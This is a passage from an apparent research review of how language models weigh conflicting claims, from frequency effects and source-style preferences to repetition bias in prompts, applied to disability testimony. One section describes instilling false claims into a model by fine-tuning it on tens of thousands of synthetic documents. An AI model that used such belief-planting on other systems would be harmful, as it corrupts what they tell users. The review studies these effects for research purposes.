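Both results depend on errors that differ from person to person. Outsiders' expectations about disability tend to be wrong in the same direction, so taking the most common answer preserves the mistake. Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform its sources when non-experts share a misconception, which requires the people who know a subject to write more about it than the people who don't. In their simulation, experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects produced a nearly perfect model even though each knew only 1% of the facts. For many disabilities, outsiders have probably written more than insiders, so this requirement probably isn't met.

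Real answers are longer than one word, so they can include both views. A model can write that outsiders usually expect a poor quality of life and that most people with the condition report a good one, provided its training text contains documents that present both views together. Greedy decoding would not remove the minority view from such an answer.

### When a view is too rare to learn

Models have limited capacity, so they can't always store enough to match the frequencies of claims in their training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when the share was 30% or less, and about 80% of them when it was 40%. More training did not help much. At a share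 of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by learning whatever reduces it most for the capacity used, so a source can be too small to be worth learning. This threshold is lower for larger models, so the percentages do not carry over to current ones. Random birth dates and employers also take more capacity to memorise than a general claim such as "most people with this condition say they are happy". The details of insiders' lives, such as how someone with ALS decides about a feeding tube, are more likely to be lost than the general claim.

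Correlations in real training data are consistent with this. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined which foods and clothes a model had memorised for 110 cultures. The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more training documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised no clothing for around 60% of the cultures. Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect errors about rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model may similarly invent plausible details to fill gaps about a rare disease that only one or two patients have described.

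The order of training also matters. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on false versions of facts. For 37.2% of the facts it had known beforehand, the model then gave either the old or the new answer, depending on how the question was worded. It gave only the new answer for 29.1% and only the old one for 12.2%. A single percentage such as 10.8% therefore simplifies what real models do, since rewording a question can change which claim the model gives.

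Frequency may also interfere when the prompt identifies an insider. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents a mathematical framework in which frequent associations in the training text can outweigh decisive information in the prompt. An ideal model would give the 90% in the example, but a real one could give less.

### Does training favour correct answers?

The calculation so far treats true and false claims alike, but correct claims might have an advantage, for example because they are more consistent with each other than mistakes are. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Because correct and wrong solutions were equally frequent, any preference for the correct answer had to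 come from something other than frequency.

In one version the errors were random, so a wrong step could take about 12 different forms on average. In the other, every problem of a given type contained the same mistake. For example, the false rule for expanding brackets turned a(b + c) into ab + c instead of ab + ac.

Researchers usually measure such preferences by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This is misleading when errors vary. Suppose a model simply matches frequencies and gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. The correct answer wins every comparison by ten to one, although the model gives correct and wrong answers the same total probability. Krestnikov instead used an aggregate share, which compares the correct answer with every wrong answer the error generator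 could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ)].

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct answer wins the pairwise test | Random errors: aggregate share | Consistent false rule: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
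| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer. This advantage is real but modest, and the pairwise test greatly exaggerates it. A second corpus, built differently, gave 59.4%. The very low shares for the smallest models are partly an artefact, because small models assign some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training. Even when trained on error-free text, the smallest model scored only 64.1% on a similar test, while the largest scored 99.7%.

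The correct answer had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any size. The shares were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The model then favored the more frequent answer. It gave the wrong answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors were less damaging. With four of them for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency matching.

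### Predictable errors and the withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov originally attributed the results to compression. A model that stores information compactly could summarise all the correct answers in one rule but would have to memorise random errors one by one, so the correct answers would take less space. A single false rule would take about as much space as the true one, so compression would give the true rule no advantage.

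Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov measured the results by aggregate share. In the first, the errors came from several false rules instead of one. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's success in the pairwise test from 47% to 79%, but its aggregate share stayed almost the same, at 47.9% and then 47.8%. In the second, the false rule used a table of constants that grew from one entry to 64. If complexity handicapped the false rule, the correct answer should have gained as the table grew, but its share in the largest model fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments had identified compression as the cause.

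The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, and it suggests that consistency often but not always protects an error. With one constant in the table, the false rule was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer still had an advantage. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

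A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong answers but varied how they were chosen for the training text. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. When it depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just below 50%.

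The models had not simply switched to the false answers. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The low share may mean only that learning the pattern made the model less confident in the correct answer, but Krestnikov's data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### From arithmetic to testimony

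Outsiders' expectations about disability resemble the consistent false rule because a reader can predict them from the question. For most serious conditions, the expected answer is "poor". If the comparison holds, next-word training would not filter out the outsiders' mistake, and the model would favor the more common account. Random misunderstandings about particular conditions would do less harm.

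Arithmetic is easier in one respect, because a model can learn the rules of multiplication and use them to check an answer, but it cannot calculate whether someone is happy after a spinal cord injury. If correct answers had no advantage over a consistent error even in most of these mathematical tests, there is little reason to expect insider testimony to have an advantage because it is true.

In other respects, real text offers a model more help than Krestnikov's problems did. It usually contains clues about who is writing. Some documents also explain that outsiders underestimate disabled people's quality of life, and cite surveys to prove it. A large model could learn from these that the common expectation is wrong. Also, neither insiders nor outsiders are right about everything. Krestnikov makes no claims about the much larger models that companies sell, so the comparison supports a suspicion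 about how models treat disability but cannot confirm it.

Ordinary use can mislead in the same way as the pairwise test. Suppose insiders write 60% of the text about a condition and describe their good lives in six equally common ways, each beginning with a different word. Outsiders write the other 40% and all use the same stock phrase. Each insider phrasing then has a probability of 10% and the outsiders' phrase has 40%, so greedy decoding produces the outsiders' phrase. Stereotypes are usually more uniform than people's accounts of their own lives, so insiders could be at a disadvantage even where they write most of the text.

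### How a model stores two contradictory claims

A model that usually gives one of two conflicting answers may have lost the other or may still have it stored. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked inside models to find out which. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. They then further trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on this material. For comparison, they trained copies on a version without the contradictions.

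These models process text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what a model would predict if it stopped at any layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. After that, the copy with consistent biographies continued to grow more certain, while the copy with contradictory biographies grew less certain as the rival answer gained probability. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

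Pham and colleagues next tried to change the answer by adjusting attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Strengthening the 30 heads that contributed most to the rival answer, a different university or employer, switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, so the rival claim was still stored and available. For passages about real subjects, the same method worked in only 48% to 78% of cases, and fewer heads supported just one of the two answers. These subjects had probably appeared many times in the models' original training data, in ways the researchers could not control.

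The researchers also looked for a general mechanism that settles contradictions across subjects. They found heads that were active in at least half of the cases, but replacing these heads' signals with those from the consistent copy changed only 3% to 29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that a model stores each claim in a separate set of components and the prompt determines which set has the stronger effect. The search was fairly coarse and left out the layers' other main component, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

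If the same is true of disability, a model that gives a gloomy answer by default could still have the insiders' account stored, and a different prompt or a little more training might bring it out. The experiment offers only limited support for this, because each claim appeared in one of two matching biographies, so it did not test a claim outnumbered 99 to 1.

### Common misconceptions and later training

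TruthfulQA (2022) tested a similar problem with 817 questions about things that people often get wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that the false answers are frequent in training text, so a model that imitates people will tend to repeat them. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "classic view" that a model gives the most frequent statement, whether or not it is true.

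Joshi and colleagues found that the default was easy to change. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. The training examples contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so they concluded that the model already had many of the correct answers and had learned to answer like a truthful kind of writer. Part of the improvement may simply have come from the model learning to say "no" more often, since that is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

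Later work has shown that TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret. Its creators replaced the multiple-choice version with a two-choice one in 2025, after other researchers showed that test-taking tricks worked on the original. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues report in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) that current models come close to human scores on the new version. But they also found that a simple program could pick out the correct answers with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions, mainly by counting negative words. They released a cleaned set of 476 questions on which this trick barely works. *BenchMarker* (2026) detected 47% of TruthfulQA online, so the answers may have been in some models' training data.

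Good scores on TruthfulQA are also weak evidence of what pretraining alone does. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models may repeat the many errors in large corpora, and that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can correct a misconception about vaccines because they have an accepted answer to train towards. For quality of life with a disability, they would first have to decide whose account to treat as correct.

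## How models learn during training which sources to trust

The thousand-document calculation assumes that a model learns equally from every document. If training gave some kinds of document extra influence, the ten insider documents might have more or less influence than their 1% share of the corpus. Researchers have looked for such differences by training models on sources that contradict each other and checking which version the models' predictions favor. The result, often called trust, is only an effect on those predictions.

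In most of these experiments, a source gained influence when other training text agreed with it. People with first-hand experience of disability could therefore have little influence on a model if their accounts contradict the usual expectations.

### Formal and informal writing

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people so that nothing about them could be in the model's earlier training data. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject and an employer. For each comparison, the researchers produced five biographies of every person in one style, such as a newspaper's, and five in another, such as a social media post's, and gave the two sets different facts. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on all the biographies. They then put each version of a fact in a short, plain sentence and checked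 which version the model gave the higher probability.

Each version appeared in five biographies, so if a model only matched frequencies, each style would have come out ahead about half the time. The table shows how often the first style in each pair came out ahead.

| Comparison | All five facts | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
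| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

Formal writing had an advantage over informal writing, but much of that advantage came from birth dates. Without them, newspapers' average win rate against social media falls from 60.7% to 56.5%. Newspapers still beat novels 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the advantage did not come from newspapers resembling the test sentences. When the researchers trained the model on one style at a time, with no contradictions, it also learned the facts in newspapers and scientific reports faster and remembered more of them.

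The strength of the preference depends on the model. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the preference grew with model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, which Li and colleagues tested in Chinese, did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time.

Much insider testimony appears in blogs and forums, so models could give it less weight because of its style alone. The results for novels are weaker evidence about memoirs, because a biography written like a novel might open with "Once upon a time", which suggests fiction. The misspellings in the biographies were also extreme, such as "hiyer edukashun". Still, a penalty for spelling errors would disadvantage people with conditions that affect spelling, such as the loss of language that can follow a stroke.

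### Trust through agreement

Li and colleagues suspected that models favor formal writing because it agreed with other text more often during pretraining. To test this with sources the models had not seen before, they had GPT-4 invent two groups of newspaper names, A and B. Biographies from these newspapers began with "According to" and one of the names.

For some of the invented people, the training data contained one biography from group A, a conflicting one from group B, and several with no source. The researchers controlled how many of the unsourced biographies repeated A's facts and how many repeated B's. They tested the model on the remaining people, for whom the data contained only one biography from each group.

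Each version of the test subjects' lives appeared once, so counting documents would favour neither version. The model showed almost no preference when the unsourced biographies of the other people supported A and B equally. As more of these biographies supported A, the model favoured A's version more often. When the ratio was 9 to 1, the preference grew with repeated passes through the data and levelled off at about the tenth.

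The cue could be quite subtle. In another version, every sourced biography cited "Global News" and a volume number, below 1,000 for group A and above 1,000 for group B. The model again learned to favour the group that the unsourced biographies supported.

Next-word training should produce this result. If nine out of ten unsourced biographies have repeated what group A said, the best guess is that an unsourced sentence about someone new will also repeat what A said. The model has learned which source the rest of the text tends to follow, rather than which source is true, since the people are fictional.

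The experiment also doesn't distinguish independent confirmation from copying, because the supporting biographies just restate the same facts. In real text, journalists and websites repeat what official bodies publish, and this repetition could lead a model to give more weight to an institution's claims even if nobody had checked them. A model that seems to favor authoritative sources may therefore be responding partly to frequency.

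Li and colleagues then tried to undo the preference for newspapers over novels. It disappeared when the unsourced biographies supported the two styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels by 9 to 1. Agreement with other text can therefore override a model's preference from pretraining. These results don't show that agreement created the preference, and the researchers acknowledge that they ran no experiment on pretraining itself.

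### How much a good record counts

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found in *Taken out of context* that a model can favor one source's claims nearly every time even if that source's record is only fairly good. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's account. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these descriptions that matched its account. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

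| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When support for TechNews was 75%, the model gave TechNews's version 92% of the time. Greedy decoding would have this effect because it chooses the most likely answer. The 60% in the last row may be chance, or the model may have had a slight prior preference for a technology outlet on chatbots.

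The model only had to recall descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also asked it to behave the way the more reliable outlet said a chatbot would, but their early results were inconclusive. A model might therefore repeat a trusted source's claim about disability without applying it, for instance when someone asks for advice about a treatment.

### Learning more from a source's later documents

A source's past reliability could also affect how much a model learns from that source's later statements. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,000 famous people, whose names were replaced with random strings (aliases). Some training documents were definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as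 a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Each definition also carried one of two tags, which were themselves random strings.

In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might say that an alias stood for Socrates, while the answers described someone else. In the second stage, the model saw correct definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often if the definition had carried the tag that was reliable in the first stage.

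The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Ordinary training leads a model to absorb later text more readily when the text has features that identified a useful source earlier in training. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. It predicted the words of both kinds of definition about equally well, but used the reliable ones more when answering questions. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new tags.

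Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested imperfect tags, where 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though other documents in the training data showed which definitions were correct. When the tags carried no information, the model relied on those other documents instead.

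The effect first became noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be partly because the smallest models had learned too little about the famous people for the definitions to help. The researchers also found the effect in three other model families, in a tiny language model they trained from scratch, and in a network that classified images. However, it disappeared if the person's name did not come last in the definition.

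In the second stage, the researchers also included correct definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, a result that has no explanation. If the model had only learned to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well with the other two. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. It is therefore unclear how much more a model trusts a source with a good record than one with no record.

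The cause of the main effect is also uncertain. Each training document changes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the direction for definitions with the reliable tag was closer to the direction for the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions. The researchers measured this similarity before training the model on any of the new definitions, but they do not know what caused it. They also considered whether the model retrieves a definition's tag when it answers, but this seems unlikely because they could not detect the tag in the model's internal activity while it processed a question.

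Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that teaching models which sources are reliable could help counter misinformation and bias. They also warn that common misunderstandings and biases dominant in society could gain influence because so much other text seems to support them. Outsiders' expectations about disability are one example.

### When credible names made no difference

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the people and institutions named in a document had little effect on what a model learned from it. They tested how thoroughly training could make a model adopt a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

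To test whether the credibility of sources matters, the researchers had another model, Claude, revise the finished documents. One version attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to plausible invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. All three were equally effective at instilling belief. A fourth version, which replaced technical language with everyday language, lowered the model's belief somewhat on some tests. That agrees with the advantage Li and colleagues found for formal writing, but the rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is hard to identify.

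Slocum and colleagues revised poor documents about a false story. The documents were vague, contradicted parts of the story, and had blank placeholders where names should have been. Making them fit the story or support it more directly made the model much more likely to adopt the false claim. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

Consistency here means that the new documents agreed with one another. Most of them contradicted what the model had learned before, but the model usually adopted the new claim. For the more plausible claims, this typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. A coherent body of dissenting text can therefore override what a model learned earlier, at least if it comes last and makes up half of what the model is then learning from, neither of which is true of insider testimony in a pretraining corpus.

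Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were harder to instil. Across 24 claims, the probability the model gave a claim beforehand was a good predictor of whether it could be instilled. The claim that life after a spinal cord injury is often good should be relatively easy to instil, because most people can easily believe it once told.

Drawing on more kinds of document, with the total number fixed, also made the model much more likely to use the claim when reasoning about related subjects, though it hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions. Outsiders' assumptions about disability appear in many kinds of text. If insider testimony appears mostly in memoirs and forums, a model might state the insiders' view when asked but still reason from the outsiders' view when discussing treatment or employment.

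### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave models different opportunities to learn whom to trust.

| What identified the source | Did sources contradict each other? | Did the new data give sources different records? | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or social media style | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Two groups of invented newspapers | Yes | Yes, except when support was equal | Grew as the records diverged |
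| TechNews or BusinessNews | Yes | Yes, except when support was equal | Large |
| Random tags | Not in the second stage | Yes, in the first stage | Small |
| Well-known, invented or no names | No | No | None found |

In the experiment on credible names, all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so no credible source ever contradicted a dubious one. The invented people and institutions had no track record, and the well-known ones had only the reputation the model had learned in pretraining. With so many documents, the model might also have adopted the claim regardless of who made it, although the drop after the switch to everyday language suggests that some scores could still change.

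The results are therefore compatible. A model can learn from its training data that one source is a better guide than another, and this matters most when the two disagree. But Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model than Li or Krasheninnikov and their colleagues did, along with full-length documents and the names of real institutions. Their result is a reason to doubt that prestige alone has much effect during training. Prestige could still affect how a model answers a prompt that contains conflicting claims with source labels, as in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026).

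### Would dissenting insiders look unreliable?

The thousand-document corpus, in which 90% of outsiders say "poor" and 90% of insiders say "good", illustrates the track record a model might learn for insiders. Suppose the model can tell from each document which kind of writer produced it, and learns how often the rest of the corpus agrees with each kind. On average, 81% of the other documents agree with an outsider's document, but only 19% agree with an insider's.

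That is a worse record than BusinessNews had when the unsourced descriptions matched it 25% of the time, and the model then gave BusinessNews's version in at most 8% of its answers. The example assumes that the insiders are right, but the calculation would be the same if they were wrong.

Frequency matching already makes the insiders' view of their quality of life unlikely to appear in an answer. If a bad record also made the model learn less from later documents with the same mark, insiders would lose influence on matters where outsiders had never contradicted them, such as how to sleep comfortably with a ventilator.

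The same rule would apply to a dissenter with credentials. The National Council on Disability has official standing, but it disagrees with what many healthcare providers have written. If other text rarely repeats the council's view, the council's track record would suffer as the insiders' does.

The problem is worse if a model keeps a separate record for each subject than if it keeps one overall record for each kind of writer. Suppose a fifth of insiders' claims concern quality of life, where 19% of other text agrees with them, and the rest concern practical matters, where 90% does. Their overall record would then be 76%, and a model that used this figure would give their claims about quality of life considerable weight. A model with separate records would use 19% for those claims, even though insiders' testimony matters most there. The experiments on newspapers, news outlets and tags cannot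 settle which kind of record is more realistic, because each used only one narrow kind of material.

### How insiders could earn trust

Insiders' documents may predict other first-hand reports well even if they predict outsiders' writing poorly. In the example, an insider's document agrees with 80% of the other insiders' documents, while an outsider's agrees with only 18% of them. A model in training would predict patients' forum posts better by relying on patients' earlier posts than on doctors' writing.

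This would help mainly when the model can recognize that it is predicting first-hand testimony, and with so few insider documents, learning to recognize it would do little to improve the model's predictions.

Outsiders' own writing about events gives a model a better opportunity to learn which accounts to trust. Newspapers report that disabled people run businesses, marry, and go to court to gain access to buildings. Such stories are easier to predict from an insider's description of a full life than from a doctor's expectation of misery. A model could therefore learn to trust the insider's account from text written by outsiders, even those who would have called the person's quality of life poor. News stories are a biased sample too, since journalists favour both tragedies and triumphs. A model would also have to connect a general statement about well-being with the details of someone's week,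 which is harder than matching an alias to Cleopatra.

Krestnikov found some evidence that such connections help correct claims, even against a consistent false rule. When Krestnikov tied the problems to checks in other areas of mathematics, the correct answer won 60.5% to 70.9% of pairwise comparisons, depending on model size, compared with 47.2% to 51.4% without the checks. However, pairwise comparisons can exaggerate a preference, and Krestnikov did not repeat the test with the stricter measure.

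Models might also carry trust in a source over from one subject to another. Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on equations by several invented writers. Each arithmetic symbol had two possible meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, some writers used the true meaning of nearly every symbol and the others used the false one. The researchers then tested the model on new writers whose equations it had seen for only some of the symbols, and it extended their apparent honesty, or lack of it, to the rest. It could not do this reliably when each writer in the training data was truthful about a different set of symbols.

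Insiders could benefit in the same way if their documents have enough in common for a model to group them. First-person accounts of living with a condition share some features, but a memoir, a forum post and a survey answer in a medical journal look very different. The same process could also help outsiders. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, and they suggest that a formal style may be one of its shared features. A doctor's gloomy forecast about life after a spinal cord injury shares that style with much accurate medical writing, so the doctor's accuracy about infections and drug doses might lead a model to treat the forecast as more reliable.

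### The missing test

None of these experiments included a source that was right while most of the other text was wrong. In the studies of invented newspapers, news outlets and tags, the reliable source was the one that other text supported. Joshi and colleagues came closer by defining truth separately. But in the version where they measured the model's internal signs of truthfulness, two of the four writers were truthful, so truthful writers were not a minority.

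Krestnikov's more recent work includes cases where correct solutions were in the minority, and the model usually favored the more common false rule. But the solutions had no source labels, so the model had no way to learn that one source was better than another.

A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could attribute 5% of the documents to a recognisable source that is always correct, and have the other 95% share a mistake about one subject. The minority source would also have the better record on all other subjects. The researchers would then introduce a new dispute on the subject of the shared mistake and see which side the model favoured. If it favoured the minority source, that source's good record elsewhere would have outweighed the majority's disagreement with it on this subject. If it favoured the majority, the researchers could add descriptions of events that fit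 only the minority's account, and measure how much of this text it takes for the model to favour that account.

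## Source labels against repetition when accounts conflict in a prompt

AI assistants that search the web put the pages they find into the prompt, and those pages often conflict. To test how models respond, researchers have changed who appears to have made a claim or how often the claim appears.

### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on conflicting descriptions. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of descriptions. In one pair, the first table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the second gave 14 August 1987. The model read both tables and had to choose one of the dates.

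The tables removed differences in writing style, and the entities were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Without source labels, each model chose the altered detail about half the time. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government offices such as a civil registry, newspapers, named people, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

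They defined source preference as the change in the model's answer when the labels appear:

SP = P(A | tables with labels) − P(A | same tables without labels),

where P(A) is the probability of the first table's answer. Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 50% without labels. If this rises to 65% when the first table comes from the registry and the second from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Many models favour whichever table comes first or second, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

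All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (named people and social media users), and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. Most models kept to this ranking when the researchers reworded the instructions or added the option "Can't be answered". Few models chose that option often, although nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct.

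The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The newspaper preference disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to large numbers.

### Two witnesses or two copies

The researchers next tested whether agreement among social media users could outweigh a government source. They varied the number of users separately from the number of times the text appeared, and measured how much each arrangement changed the models' source preference compared with a single social media table.

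| Social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift (points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, one from each user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | Government |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 | Social media |

Repeating one user's table had nearly as much influence as showing two users in separate tables, which is known as repetition bias. If the models had counted distinct sources, the first two arrangements would have had the same effect and the third would have had none. Most models even favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table with a source. The bias was strongest when neither side had a source, so labels still had some effect.

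*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that the way a prompt divides evidence into records affects how much weight models give it, even when no text repeats. The researchers gave four models the same 160 words in support of one answer, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the share of probability on its answer by 10 to 33 points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The direction of the effect held when the two prompts had the same length and number of headings.

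Insiders could lose influence this way when one article, such as Albrecht and Devlieger's, combines many people's testimony, like the table that named two users. A gloomy sentence repeated on 50 websites can reach a model as 50 records. Neither experiment used numbers that large, though, and a model might give extra weight to an article that states how many people it covers.

### When copies stop working

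Repetition does not always have such a strong effect. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models one or more news reports of a claim about an invented person and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
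|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 was tested in both studies, with different results. In the test with tables, repeating one user's table was enough to change its preference, but three copies from one outlet did not lead it to accept a claim as true. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that must choose between two equally plausible dates has little except repetition to base its choice on, whereas a model judging a single claim can reject it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 also accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three.

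Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that models largely discounted an identical message the second time. A different message proposing the same answer added influence, but less than the first message had. The test questions were arithmetic problems, which the models could try to solve themselves.

Tests with exact copies are therefore a poor guide to how outsiders' views about disability would affect an answer, because those views seldom recur word for word. Different outlets usually express the same assumption in different words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim presented that way. When a note explained that the three wordings were rewrites of one story, the model accepted 36% of the false claims.

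Such notes can also make a model discount repeated claims too much. With a note that three copies shared one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones after a single report with no note. Three copies should count for as much as one report, but here they counted for less. If three newspapers quoted the same memoir, a label saying so could lead a model to disregard the memoir.

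### Training a model to ignore repetition

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to assess the credibility of each source and not to let repetition influence its choice. When Schuster, Gautam and Markert tried this, the bias weakened, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. The "teacher" was the original model and the "student" was a copy with some adjustable parameters. The student minimised

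L = 0.2 · D(T₁‖S₁) + 0.8 · D(T₁‖S₂),

where T₁ and S₁ are the teacher's and student's answers when each table appears once, S₂ is the student's answer when one table appears twice, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if repetition changes its answer.

The student was trained with newspapers and named people as sources, then tested with two new source types, governments and social media users. The researchers also kept an instruction in the prompt to consider credibility. When an unsourced table appeared twice against a single government table, the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated table came from social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points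 to 7.2, and the model's preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

The results come from one small model choosing between tables, and the researchers do not know whether the method works on realistic documents. The training target is also a problem for insiders, because the student learns to keep the teacher's ranking of sources, whatever that ranking is. This would protect a disabled person's single account from another individual's repeated claim, but it would also protect an official estimate from many disabled people who disagree with it. After training, the model responded more similarly to two users in separate tables and two users named over one table. The single table had little effect to begin with, so a genuine second witness probably lost influence along with the copy.

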